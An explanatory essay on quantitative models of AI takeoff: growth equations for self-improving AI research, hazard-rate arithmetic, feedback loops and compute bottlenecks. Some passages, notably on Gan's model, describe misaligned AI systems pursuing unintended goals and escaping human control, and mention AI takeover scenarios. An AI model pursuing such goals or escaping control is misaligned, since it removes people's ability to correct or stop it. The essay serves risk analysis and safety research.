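# Quantitative models of harm from rapid capability gain in AI systems

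## What is rapid capability gain, and what is a model of its harm?

Rapid capability gain is a rise in the abilities of AI systems that is fast compared with the time people need to understand it and respond. Capability means how well a system performs tasks on a stated measure, such as the share of a set of programming problems it solves or the length of job it can finish unaided. Researchers worry most about gains that come from AI doing AI research. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on an expert workshop at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, found that the leading AI companies already use their best models to help build better ones. *Takeoff* is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level research ability to far beyond it. An *intelligence explosion* is a takeoff driven by AI systems that build better AI systems.

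A model of harm from rapid capability gain estimates how likely it is that something goes badly wrong during takeoff, and how that likelihood depends on the speed of takeoff. The most discussed harm is loss of control, a state in which people can no longer correct, stop or replace AI systems.

In September 2026, GovAI published *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, which urges heads of government to prepare for years of AI progress arriving within months. Its authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks an AI takeover is possible within six to twelve months and wants a pause. Sceptics such as Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, doubt that self-improvement leads to an explosion at all.

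### Good's argument

The statistician I. J. Good described the idea of rapid capability gain in 1965, in a passage that Ord (2026) quotes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that left human intelligence far behind. Ord notes that Good implicitly assumed that this step repeats, with one system building a second, the second building a third, and so on.

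The premises give a reason to think that machines could go on improving without human help, but they don't fix how long each round of design takes or how much each round adds. Suppose that every machine improved on its predecessor by half as much as its predecessor had improved on the one before. The improvements would never stop, but together they would add up to only twice the first one. Ord allows for cases like this, in which the gains fizzle out, as well as explosive ones. Good's "unquestionably" was therefore too strong, and much of the later mathematics is an attempt to find out what he would have needed to assume.

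*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early, so caution is not its main argument. In the famous passage, which Gizmodo reprints, Good writes that the machine would be the last invention people need make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to control it. People who quote the line often drop this condition, though nearly all of the danger comes from the possibility that it won't be met.

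### How fast is fast?

The best-known terms for the speed of capability gain come from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which classifies takeoffs by how long it takes to get from human-level machine intelligence to radical superintelligence. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading guide to the chapter on this transition, gives the categories: a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. Bostrom thought a fast or moderate takeoff likely and could not exclude a slow one. The guide lays out the argument in ten steps and finds it unconvincing.

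Other writers draw the lines elsewhere. Cotton-Barratt and Ord, in an essay from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, count a takeoff of months, weeks or days as fast and one of years or decades as slow, so an eight-month takeoff is fast on their scale and moderate on Bostrom's. GovAI defines an intelligence explosion as years of AI progress compressed into months or less. A large 2023 survey of machine learning researchers, reported in Hastings-Woodhouse's *Are we close to an intelligence explosion?* (2025), defined it as technological progress becoming more than ten times faster within five years because AI has automated most research and development. Fifty-three percent of respondents gave that at least a 50 percent chance. The survey's definition concerns technology in general, and the world could meet GovAI's definition well before it met the survey's. Forethought's *Three types of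 intelligence explosion* says that any exact threshold is fairly arbitrary, which seems right. But because the definitions differ, two people can expect the same eight-month takeoff and still disagree about whether it will be "fast".

Capability, unlike clock time, has no agreed unit, and this causes more trouble than the choice of thresholds. Ord gives the example of chess programs, whose Elo ratings have risen roughly linearly over time. But an Elo rating is the logarithm of a more basic quantity, a player's strength, and the ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds that one beats the other. Measured in strength, the same programs have improved exponentially. Both descriptions are correct. Reliability has the same ambiguity. If a system goes from 99 percent to 99.9 percent correct, we can describe the gain as less than one percentage point or as ten times as many tasks between mistakes.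 A statement that capability "doubled" or "accelerated" therefore means little without a stated measure.

One way round the problem is to define takeoff by two milestones and count the months between them. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, starts at the Automated Coder, an AI that fully automates software engineering, and ends at top-expert-dominating AI, which beats top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. It estimates a year and a half from one to the other if nobody slows down. The number of months is then well defined, provided people can recognise the milestones when they arrive, but what counts as "halfway" between them is still a matter of convention.

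### Fast compared with what?

Capability gain is "rapid" when new models arrive quickly relative to the time a laboratory needs to fix faults in them. Suppose a laboratory needs six months to find a fault in a new model, understand it and work out a remedy. If a new generation of models arrives every two years, the remedy is ready for most of that generation's life. If a new generation arrives every three months, the same laboratory, working at the same speed, is two generations further on by the time the remedy is ready, and the remedy may no longer work.

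People have to do at least three things in the time available: notice that something is wrong, do the research that would fix it, and decide what to do. Toner and colleagues describe two ways automated research could make problems harder to notice. Faster progress leaves less time to notice them. And as AI does more of the work, the research process is likely to produce less that people can read, so each week of monitoring also reveals less. Ord adds that bigger jumps between releases would take away society's chance to learn from the harm that moderately powerful systems do. In the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) warn that annual assessments will be too slow if transformative capabilities emerge in the late 2020s. An annual review would happen only once or twice during an eighteen-month takeoff.

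Decisions may be the hardest part to speed up. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) imagines the technology and politics of the century after 1925 compressed into ten years. In this scenario, the Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has about 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that a decision made within twenty-four hours would probably have been different and much riskier. The problem is what the paper calls asymmetric acceleration, in which technology speeds up but people do not. If everything sped up equally, including people, history would run the same course in less time. Speeding up only technology tenfold is like leaving technology alone and keeping everyone awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

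The argument for danger therefore assumes that capability grows faster than protection, which may not hold in every area. AI that speeds up capability research might also speed up safety research. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has argued that today's models already make safety research far more productive than it was a few years ago. Whether protection keeps pace is an empirical question, which is one reason we can't judge the danger from a curve of rising capability alone.

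### The four links

To get from a capability curve to an amount of harm, a quantitative model needs four links:

1. a path of capability over time;
2. a way in which capability creates danger;
3. a way in which protection reduces danger;
4. a measure of the harm.

A recent model by the economist Li Gan contains all of them. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) measures capability by an index that is 0 when the Automated Coder arrives and 1 when top-expert-dominating AI does. At full speed, the index takes 18 months to rise from 0 to 1, which is the AI Futures Project's estimate. It rises because the laboratory's compute (the chips and computing time it uses to train, test and run models) doubles every six months and because better models speed up research. For the same compute, research is ten times as fast at the top of the index as at the bottom.

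Danger in Gan's model comes from misalignment, meaning AI systems that pursue goals their developers did not intend. A more capable system is more likely to have such goals and better able to escape control, so danger rises with the index. Some of the danger builds up while a system is in use, and some comes with each advance to a stronger system.

Protection comes from safety knowledge, a stock of methods for aligning, inspecting and testing models. Each addition of a fixed size to the stock halves the danger from a model of a given capability, and the knowledge also protects against later models. With the values Gan fitted, a laboratory that put all its compute into safety research would halve the danger every 2.9 months. In a related model, from *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), a laboratory spends only its usual share on safety, and the figures imply that the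 danger halves about every eight months. Gan says nobody has measured the productivity of safety research in units like these. The link between safety research and protection is therefore the weakest of the four in the model, and much of Gan's paper is about what a regulator can promise without knowing that productivity.

The measure of harm is the probability of an irreversible loss of human control before takeoff ends. It excludes the pandemics, cyberattacks and lost jobs that GovAI also lists, as well as any catastrophe after the final milestone. A model that used expected deaths or economic losses instead might rank the same policies differently.

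At full speed both models give a probability of 75 percent, because the modellers set the size of the danger to reproduce that figure from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. If that starting figure is about right, the equations give the effect of changing something, such as the pace or the amount of safety research.

### Adding up danger over time

Models of this kind usually express danger as a hazard rate, a notion that economists also use for environmental catastrophes. The hazard rate at a given moment is the monthly chance of the catastrophe striking then, provided that it has not struck already. Adding it up over the months gives the cumulative hazard. If λ(t) stands for the hazard rate at time t, the cumulative hazard H over a period of length T, and the probability P of a catastrophe within that period, are

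H = ∫₀ᵀ λ(t) dt  and  P = 1 − e^(−H).

In Gan's example, the hazard is 1 percent a month for a year, which gives a cumulative hazard of 12 × 0.01 = 0.12. The probability of a catastrophe during the year is therefore P = 1 − e^(−0.12), or about 11 percent. The result is slightly below 12 percent because each month's risk applies only if no catastrophe has happened in earlier months. The AI Futures Project has suggested 1 percent as a possible monthly limit on the existential risk that each leading company may impose.

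The correction hardly matters for small hazards, where one can simply add up the monthly percentages, but it matters a lot for large ones. A probability of 75 percent corresponds to a cumulative hazard of about 1.39, the natural logarithm of 4. Halving that hazard lowers the probability to 50 percent, not 37.5, and halving it again lowers the probability to about 29 percent. A safety measure that halves the hazard therefore takes off 25 percentage points in the first case and 21 in the second, although it works equally well in both. Modellers therefore tend to compare policies by cumulative hazard and convert to a probability only at the end.

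The hazard rate can change over time, and in a takeoff it presumably would. Six months at 1 percent a month followed by six at 3 percent give a cumulative hazard of 0.24 and a probability of about 21 percent. The reverse order gives the same result because P depends only on the sum of the monthly rates, so readers can't tell from P alone which months are the most dangerous.

Most models of takeoff have no hazard rate. They contain only the capability path, an equation that relates the speed of improvement to the level already reached and produces a curve or a date. Ord's paper lists several reasons why self-improving AI might be extremely dangerous, then explicitly sets them aside to study the dynamics. Such a model can show capability rising a thousandfold in a year and still be compatible with any probability of catastrophe from 0 to 1. The capability path matters for harm because the other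 links depend on it. In Gan's model, it determines how dangerous each month is and how many months are available for safety research, so a mistake in the path carries through to the final probability.

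## How do equations describe AI that speeds up its own development?

The simplest equation for the capability path comes from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. It is a ratio:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance.

One model sets the rate of change of a system's intelligence equal to optimization power divided by recalcitrance. Optimization power is the design effort that goes into making the system more intelligent, whether it comes from the developers, the rest of the world or the system itself. Recalcitrance is the system's resistance to improvement. As long as people do nearly all the work, a better system hardly changes optimization power. Once the system does most of the work, optimization power rises with intelligence, and the growth path depends on how recalcitrance changes. If optimization power is proportional to intelligence, I, and recalcitrance stays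 constant, I grows exponentially. If recalcitrance instead rises in proportion to I, the two cancel and I grows linearly. If recalcitrance falls in proportion to 1/I, the rate of change is proportional to I², and the solution reaches infinity at a finite date.

The ratio is useful for organising the question, but it can't be used by itself to make predictions, because neither quantity has a unit. One could explain any takeoff speed afterwards by assuming a suitable level of recalcitrance, such as a low level for a fast takeoff.

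Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, had worked with something measurable in 1985: the speed of computers. Ord retells the example. Computing speed had been doubling at regular intervals, the pattern that engineers call Moore's law. Suppose that AI systems take over the labour that keeps the doublings coming. Each doubling of computing speed then doubles the speed of the digital researchers, who finish the next doubling in half the time. If the first doubling takes 2 years, the next takes 1 year, the one after that half a year, and so on. The total is

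2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years,

so after four years the sum has run through infinitely many doublings.

This works only because every doubling needs the same amount of research. In Bostrom's terms, recalcitrance falls as 1/I, since the same effort that once added one unit of speed later adds a thousand. Ord points out, however, that sustaining Moore's law has taken more and more labour and capital, and that chips have physical limits. A realistic equation needs a term for the rising difficulty of research, and recent authors have taken that term from economics.

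### The standard equation

The economist Charles Jones published a model of technological progress in 1995 that most recent work on AI takeoff adapts. Its central equation is

dA/dt = δ · L^λ · A^(1−β).

A is the level of technology, dA/dt is the speed at which it improves, L is the number of researchers and δ is a constant for how productive they are. The exponent λ, at most 1, accounts for researchers repeating each other's work and getting in each other's way. With λ = 0.5, four times as many researchers make progress only twice as fast. This λ is a fixed number, unrelated to the hazard rate λ(t). The exponent β, greater than 0, accounts for ideas getting harder to find. With β = 0.5, the same team achieves half the annual percentage growth once A has quadrupled.

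In Jones's model, the growth rate of A declines forever if the number of researchers is fixed. Steady exponential growth requires the number of researchers to grow exponentially. This roughly matches the twentieth century, when research effort multiplied while economic growth stayed about constant.

AI changes the supply of researchers. Let A now stand for the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much research labour it supplies per unit of compute, and let C be the amount of compute available to run it. If AI does all the research, the labour supply is L = C · A. Substituting this into Jones's equation gives

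dA/dt = δ · (C·A)^λ · A^(1−β) = δ · C^λ · A^(1+λ−β).

If compute stays fixed, δ·C^λ is just a constant k, and the equation has the form "rate of improvement = k times A to the power p", with a growth exponent of

p = 1 + λ − β.

Improving the software enlarges the workforce, which adds λ to the exponent, but also uses up the easy ideas, which subtracts β. Growth is faster than exponential when λ is larger than β. Jones's equation was meant to explain why growth does not explode, but one substitution is enough to make an explosion possible.

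### What the growth exponent does

Under this equation each doubling of A takes 2^(1−p) times as long as the one before. Suppose the first doubling takes 6 months. The rest follows from the exponent:

| Growth exponent | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Tenth doubling | First ten doublings (about 1,000-fold) | All doublings together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.072 | 11.2 months | 83.6 months | no finite total |
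| 1 | 1 | 6 months | 60 months | no finite total |
| 1.1 | 0.933 | 3.2 months | 44.8 months | 89.6 months |
| 1.5 | 0.707 | 8 days | 19.8 months | 20.5 months |

With an exponent of 1.1, each doubling takes about 7 percent less time than the one before, and infinitely many doublings fit into about 90 months. With an exponent of 1.5, they fit into about 20 months. With an exponent of 0.9, each doubling takes longer than the one before, but growth never stops.

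Early on, exponents just above and just below the threshold of 1 give similar growth, despite the sharp contrast in the last column. An eightfold improvement takes 16.8 months with an exponent of 1.1 and 19.3 months with 0.9. During those first three doublings, an observer could hardly tell which side of the threshold the exponent was on, and the difference would matter little to anyone trying to keep AI safe. A jump from 1.1 to 1.5 matters much more, even though both values lead to explosive growth.

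Nobody needs to believe that anything becomes infinite, and Ord isn't sure that anyone in the field does. He compares these singularities to those in physics, which mark where a model must break down and something it omits must take over. Because a curve of this kind covers a huge range of capability in a short time, it could describe most of a takeoff well and still fail before the end.

### Returns to software research

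Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, derives the same threshold in a different way. The paper starts with a toy world in which all progress consists of writing papers. A fixed stock of chips at first runs one AI researcher, who writes one paper a month. The papers let more researchers run on the same chips by reducing the computing power each one needs, but they don't make any researcher smarter.

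In one version, the first doubling of efficiency takes 2 papers, the next 6 and the one after that 18. The chips run one AI researcher, then two, then four, and each produces a paper a month, so the doublings take 2 months, 3 months and 4.5 months. Progress slows because the number of papers needed grows faster than the number of researchers. In another version, the doublings need 2 papers, then 3, then 4.5, so they take 2 months, 1.5 months and just over 1.1 months, and the whole infinite series takes 8 months. On the boundary between these two cases, each doubling needs exactly twice as many papers as the last and takes the same amount of time.

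Returns to software research measure this as the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Progress accelerates if that number is above 1. If the fizzling world began with one paper already written, its total goes from 1 to 3 to 9 to 27, tripling with each doubling of efficiency, so its returns are log 2 ÷ log 3, or 0.63. If the explosive world began with four papers, its total goes from 4 to 6 to 9 to 13.5, growing by half each time, so its returns are log 2 ÷ log 1.5, or 1.71.

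To connect this number with Jones's equation, Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, integrates the equation and finds that A^β grows in step with cumulative research, after an allowance for duplication. When research effort grows at a steady percentage rate, A^β therefore grows like L^λ, and A itself like L^(λ/β). Cumulative effort grows at the same rate as L. Doubling it doubles A λ/β times, so

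returns to software research = λ/β.

This exceeds 1 exactly when λ exceeds β, which is also when the growth exponent 1 + λ − β exceeds 1. The two numbers agree about *whether* growth accelerates, but they are different numbers, and it doesn't help that Ord writes r for the exponent while Forethought writes r for the returns. A little algebra relates them:

growth exponent = 1 + β × (returns − 1).

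Returns of 1.2 thus give an exponent of 1.16 if β is 0.8, but only 1.04 if β is 0.2. With a first doubling of 6 months, all the doublings together take 57 months if β is 0.8 and 219 months if it is 0.2. With only an estimate of the returns, we can tell which side of the threshold we are on, but not how fast progress would be.

Forethought calculates speeds from its model by ignoring duplicated effort, which amounts to setting λ to 1. If the first doubling after full automation takes a month and the returns are 3, each doubling takes 63 percent as long as the last, and the next four take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days. If the returns are 0.7, which is below the threshold for acceleration, each doubling takes 35 percent longer than the last, and the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Even then, the software becomes about 30 times better in a bit under a year, starting from systems that can already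 do all of AI research.

The paper offers indirect evidence for the assumption that each doubling of effort produces a constant number of software doublings. Researchers find the easier ideas first, and each idea tends to improve software by a percentage rather than a fixed amount. The prices of transistors and solar panels have fallen by a steady percentage with each doubling of cumulative production, over several orders of magnitude. Economic growth and research spending have a similar relationship. All of this evidence comes from periods when inputs were growing exponentially, rather than from cases where the stock of chips was fixed. Forethought lists this assumption among those most likely to overturn its analysis if wrong.

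### Several kinds of research at once

In the equations so far, only software improves. But better AI could also help design chips, run factories and earn money for more research, and each of these would help improve AI further.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, give a rule for combining feedback loops. The strength of a loop is the product of the elasticities along it, where an elasticity is the percentage by which an output rises when an input rises by 1 percent. Growth accelerates if the sum of the loops' strengths is above 1.

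The baseline model of Cunningham and colleagues has two loops. Software efficiency affects its own further improvement directly, and it also raises AI capability, which speeds up research. Suppose the direct elasticity is 0.3, 1 percent more efficiency gives 0.8 percent more capability, and 1 percent more capability gives 0.6 percent more research progress. The total is then 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.78, and growth slows down. If AI became so useful that the 0.6 rose to 0.9, the total would be 1.02 and growth would accelerate. In the standard model, the direct loop contributes 1 − β and the research loop contributes λ, for a total of 1 + λ − β. But Cunningham and colleagues let the elasticities change over time, so the total can exceed 1 for a while, causing a spurt of growth, and then fall back when some input runs short.

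Their framework builds on *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026), which models the economy as a network of research sectors. Progress and automation in one sector make research in the others more productive, creating a technological feedback loop. There is also an economic loop, in which higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together outweigh the rising difficulty of finding ideas.

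A two-sector model shows why links between fields matter. In this model, the supply of AI labour equals software efficiency times chip quality, and that labour does all the research in both fields, each of which follows its own Jones equation. When growth is steady, each field's growth rate equals its returns to research (its own λ/β) times the growth rate of labour. Since labour's growth rate is the sum of the two fields' growth rates, labour can sustain its own growth if the two returns add up to 1, and growth accelerates if they add up to more. With returns of 0.7 in software and 0.5 in chips, growth would fade in either field alone, but it accelerates when the two are combined because their returns add up to 1.2.

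So evidence that acceleration would fizzle out in software research can't by itself rule out explosive growth. In a simple simulation, Davidson and colleagues find that full automation of software research, with only 5 percent automation elsewhere, leads to a singularity within six years. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?*, a qualitative companion piece, draws on mathematics by two of the same authors. It estimates the chance that a loop can sustain acceleration by itself at about 50 percent for software, 65 percent for chip technology and 80 percent for chip production. These figures are judgments, not measurements. They slightly weaken the case for worrying about a sudden takeoff, because the software loop, which could run fastest since it needs no new factories, has the lowest estimated chance of sustaining acceleration. The condition for acceleration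 also describes only the long run, so a network whose total is above 1 because of its chip factories may take years to accelerate noticeably.

### Fast growth without a singularity

In the standard equation, growth is either at most exponential or headed for infinity at a finite date, with nothing in between. Ord shows that this is a side effect of using powers of A. He replaces k·A^p with an arbitrary function f:

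dA/dt = f(A).

At level A, a small gain dA takes a time of dA/f(A). The time needed to climb from the starting level A₀ all the way to infinity is the sum of these small times,

t* = ∫ dA/f(A), from A₀ to ∞.

Ord's blow-up condition is that the integral is finite and f stays positive throughout. When it holds, A reaches infinity at the date t*, which Ord calls singular growth. If the integral is infinite, A never reaches infinity. The condition requires f to stay positive because otherwise A would stop growing before reaching infinity.

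For f(A) = A^p the integral is finite whenever p is above 1, so in that family all faster-than-exponential growth leads to a singularity. If f(A) = A·log A, growth is still faster than exponential, because f rises faster than A. But the integral of 1/(A·log A) is log(log A), which grows without limit, though very slowly, so there is no singularity. If B is the logarithm of A, the equation becomes dB/dt = B, so the *logarithm* grows exponentially and A grows as an exponential of an exponential. If time is in years and A starts at 10, it is above 500 after one year, above 24 million after two, and around 10²⁰ after three. A is finite on every date, but for people living through such growth, the lack of a singularity would make little practical difference.

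Such functions are rare. A·log A·log(log A) also avoids a singularity, as do longer products of the same kind, but raising the final factor to any power above 1 brings the singularity back. Ord suggests that A·log A could arise if A is the number of AI researchers and each is slightly more productive in a larger community because ideas spread. If that benefit is proportional to log A, total progress is proportional to A·log A. The futurist Ray Kurzweil preferred this form because he found it hard to see how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge. But any duplicated work, or any decline in the supply of easy ideas, would push growth out of this narrow zone, and Ord would consider it a minor case if it weren't for the effect of time delays.

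The general equation also shows that a short record of accelerating growth proves little about whether a singularity will follow. If capability grows by 10 percent in one month, 20 percent in the next and 30 percent in the one after, and the pattern continues, A grows roughly as e^(0.05t²), with t in months. This is faster than exponential, which would lead to a singularity in the standard models, but here A stays finite at all times. Whether the integral converges depends on f at all levels up to infinity, so no measurement over a limited range can settle it. Ord accepts a local growth exponent above 1 as evidence for an explosion, but only as limited evidence.

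### The time it takes to go round the loop

In a differential equation, every improvement in AI speeds up research immediately. Real improvements arrive in steps, because someone has to design a new model, train it and put it to work before it can help with the next one. Ord compares this to a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker. If the two are 30 metres apart, the howl builds up in steps of about a tenth of a second, the time sound takes to travel between them. Those steps are too short to notice, but a step in AI development can last months.

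To include the steps, let A_n be the level of AI after n trips round the loop, and write

A_(n+1) = A_n + f(A_n).

If f(A) = A² and A starts at 1, adding f(A) at each step gives 1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806, 3,263,442. The continuous version, dA/dt = A², has the solution A = 1/(1 − t), which becomes infinite at t = 1, when the stepwise version has only reached 2. For any choice of f, the stepwise version stays finite at every step, because it has added only finitely many finite amounts.

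The delay makes a practical difference well before A would reach infinity. With the table's growth exponent of 1.5 and the same constant k, A reaches infinity after 20.5 months in the continuous equation. If a new system starts contributing only every three months, A is only about 17 times its starting level after 21 months. It passes 1,000 after 33 months, compared with just under 20 in the continuous equation.

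Trips may get shorter as AI speeds up training and testing. Ord therefore gives each trip its own length, the generation time T_n. The result, which he calls a time-embedded difference equation, has one sequence for how good AI is after each trip and another for when each trip ends. Trip n ends at time T_1 + T_2 + … + T_n. If generation time starts at half a year and halves with every trip, infinitely many trips fit into one year. If it shrinks as 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on, the sum grows without limit, so infinitely many trips cannot fit into any finite time.

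His singularity theorem states exactly when A becomes infinite at a finite date. It does so if and only if

1. the generation times add up to a finite total, and
2. the improvements, added over all trips, grow without bound.

The proof has three cases. If the generation times have no finite total, only finitely many trips finish before any given date, and their improvements add up to a finite amount. If the improvements have a finite total, A stays below a fixed limit however many trips there are. If the generation times have a finite total but the improvements don't, infinitely many trips finish by a certain date, and A passes every finite level before then.

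Meeting one condition can't make up for failing the other. Ord illustrates this with two extreme loops. In the first, generation time shrinks as 1/n, and there is no singularity even though every trip multiplies A by 2^A. The second loop does produce a singularity, although trip n adds only 1/n to A, because its generation time shrinks slightly faster, as 1/n^1.01. On this account, singular growth comes from loops that get shorter fast enough, and how much each loop achieves is almost irrelevant.

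The example also shows that the theorem, which classifies how equations behave in the limit, doesn't rank takeoffs by how dangerous they are. Suppose the first trip takes a month and A starts at 1. In the loop *without* a singularity, A is 2 after one trip, 8 after two and 2,048 after three, which takes less than two months in total, and the next trip multiplies it by 2^2048. In the loop *with* a singularity, a million trips raise A by only about 14, so this loop is the safer of the two.

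Solomonoff's example passes the test because each generation is twice as fast as the one before. Hans Moravec, a roboticist, later found that a much weaker speed-up is enough. Growth still passes if machines of generation n are n² times as fast as the first, but not if they are only n times as fast. Whether growth is singular depends on generation time rather than the more familiar doubling time. If a new system arrives every six months but brings one doubling, then two, then four, the doubling time falls towards zero while the generation time stays the same, and growth is explosive but not singular. Ord suggests requiring the leading laboratories to report their generation times, which seem easier to collect than most of what researchers would like to know.

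### What happens when the loop can't get shorter

Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation time can approach zero. Some loops take only seconds, such as an AI system rewriting the tools and instructions that make up the software around a model. But those loops affect only a small part of what makes AI better, and they would soon run out of improvements if nothing else changed. Better training methods take months to put into practice, and a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines might take decades. AI could shorten each of these loops by a large factor and still reach a minimum length.

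If there is such a floor, and if each trip improves AI by a roughly constant percentage, Ord expects a takeoff to go through several phases. At first, people do the research, and growth is exponential at the pace they set. As AI takes over more of the work, generation time falls and growth becomes faster than exponential. Once generation time reaches its floor, growth is exponential again, at a much higher rate. Finally, A levels off as it approaches some ceiling, which makes the whole curve S-shaped.

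Suppose that each development cycle improves AI by 20 percent, that the first takes 12 months, and that each later cycle is 10 percent shorter than the one before. With no minimum cycle length, infinitely many cycles fit into 120 months, so AI capability becomes infinite at month 120. A one-month minimum changes nothing for the first 24 cycles, which take about 110 months and make AI roughly 80 times better than at the start. After that, AI capability doubles every 3.8 months, and by month 120 it is about 400 times its starting level.

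The usual equation for the last phase is the logistic,

dA/dt = kA − kA²/K,

in which the second term is negligible while A is small and brings growth to a halt as A nears the ceiling K. How high K might be is a separate matter, and Ord lists several candidates. There may be limits to what even a perfect reasoner can work out without experiments, limits to what one star's resources can support, and limits to silicon chips or neural networks. There may also be limits set by the training data, or by flaws in the systems that start the process. Some of these lie far below others. Writers who assume that an intelligence explosion must end in something close to omniscience have silently chosen the highest.

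A takeoff can be dangerous even with a floor. Ord notes that if AI only made research ten times as fast, without changing the shape of the curve, we would still get a decade's progress every year, along with many of the dangers.

### What the equations leave out

The largest omission from these equations is intelligence. When A stands for computational efficiency, progress means the same chips can run more copies of the same AI researcher. Ord calls the result a labour explosion and says that nobody has yet properly modelled an *intelligence* explosion. Tadepalli points out that research output in the standard model depends only on the total amount of labour. This implies that enough first-year computer science students could outdo Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models, which few people in the field would believe. For the same reason, a million copies of a mediocre AI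 may not be able to replace one good one.

Ord regards the efficiency model as something of a lower bound, since AI could also work on becoming more intelligent and would presumably do so when that paid better. This is right if AI can already do every part of the research. Tadepalli shows what changes if it can't. In this model, research consists of many tasks, and more work on one is a poor substitute for work on another. AI can do a share α of the tasks, which is Tadepalli's narrow meaning of "capability", and people must do the rest. Progress in AI both raises efficiency on the tasks AI can do and shrinks the share it can't. Growth accelerates only if both of these hold:

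λη > β  and  λμ > (1 − σ)β.

When the technology level rises by 1 percent, efficiency rises by η percent and the human-only share of tasks shrinks by μ percent. σ, which is between 0 and 1, measures how easily one task can substitute for another. The condition on capability is new, but the condition on efficiency is the same as before, λ > β, when η is 1.

Greater efficiency alone can't cause an explosion, because people become the bottleneck. With σ = 0.5, if AI can do nine-tenths of the tasks, even unlimited AI labour can't raise research output beyond 100 times what the same people would produce without AI. Halving the share of tasks that only humans can do quadruples that ceiling, but an explosion requires the share to keep shrinking fast enough. Greater capability isn't enough by itself either, because if AI can do more tasks but gets no more efficient, the same fixed amount of AI labour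 is spread more thinly. The human-only share never has to reach zero, so Tadepalli gets an explosion without full automation, whereas Good's argument and Forethought's model both start from full automation.

The standard equation also omits some of the compute that laboratories need. C is the compute that runs AI researchers, but laboratories also use compute to train new models and carry out experiments. A shortage of compute for this work could stop an explosion that the equation allows. Tadepalli explicitly leaves out this constraint. Most of the models also hold λ and β constant across an enormous range of technology, although they may well change as AI takes over and must change near any physical limit.

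Finally, the equations leave out how people might react. Growth is exactly exponential only if the exponent is exactly 1, which looks like an impossible coincidence. Forethought suggests that politics could still produce it, much as governments tightened restrictions when COVID cases rose and dropped them when cases fell. If AI progress frightened people, they might slow it down, and if it stalled, they might lift the restrictions, keeping growth near a threshold where the technology alone would never stay.

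## What could slow the acceleration, and what has been measured?

Once AI can do research, labour is unlikely to be the input that runs short. GovAI estimates that OpenAI's chips can generate about 10 trillion tokens (fragments of words) a day, and that an AI system uses about 500,000 tokens for a day's research work. That amounts to some 20 million automated researchers, give or take a factor of ten, while the leading companies employ thousands of people. The estimate assumes that expert-level systems will cost no more to run than today's. In the growth equation,

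dA/dt = δ · L^λ · A^(1−β),

a workforce of this size makes L, the supply of research labour, enormous. Whether progress accelerates then depends on what else research needs.

### Compute for experiments

The growth equation leaves out the chips that researchers need to test ideas by training models. Economists add them by replacing L with a combination of labour and research compute. How much this combination rises when only labour rises depends on the *elasticity of substitution*, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. Formally, σ is the percentage by which a cost-minimising firm raises its ratio of compute to labour when labour becomes 1 percent more expensive relative to compute.

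Take a laboratory with ten researchers and enough chips for ten experiments a week. If every idea needs one researcher and one full experiment, the elasticity is 0, and hiring ninety more people achieves nothing. If the extra people can pick better experiments, or get the same answer from smaller ones, the elasticity is higher. The standard formula, with equal weight on labour and compute, gives the following results when labour grows 1,000-fold and compute stays fixed:

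| Elasticity of substitution | Research effort multiplied by |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | just under 2 |
| 1 | 32 |
| 2.58 | about 330 |

With an elasticity of 0.5, research effort can't exceed 2, even with unlimited labour. But this cap depends on the weights. If compute had a tenth of the weight, the cap would be 10, and a laboratory could speed up a great deal before reaching it.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, derive how this changes the condition for accelerating growth. If σ is above 1, the condition is still λ > β. If σ is exactly 1, λ counts only in proportion to labour's weight in research, which makes acceleration harder. If σ is below 1, λ eventually drops out of the growth exponent, leaving 1 − β, so growth can accelerate only if β is negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find as technology advances. Whitfill and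 Wu think this is implausible, because a fixed team of people could then produce an explosion without any AI.

To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu collected 27 company-years of data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, covering headcounts, wages, chip rental prices and training compute. Chips became much cheaper relative to researchers over this period. If companies raised compute per employee more than in proportion to this change, compute and researchers are good substitutes. Whitfill and Wu fitted a line to the logarithms of compute per employee and of wages relative to chip rental prices. The slope, which is their estimate of σ, was 2.58.

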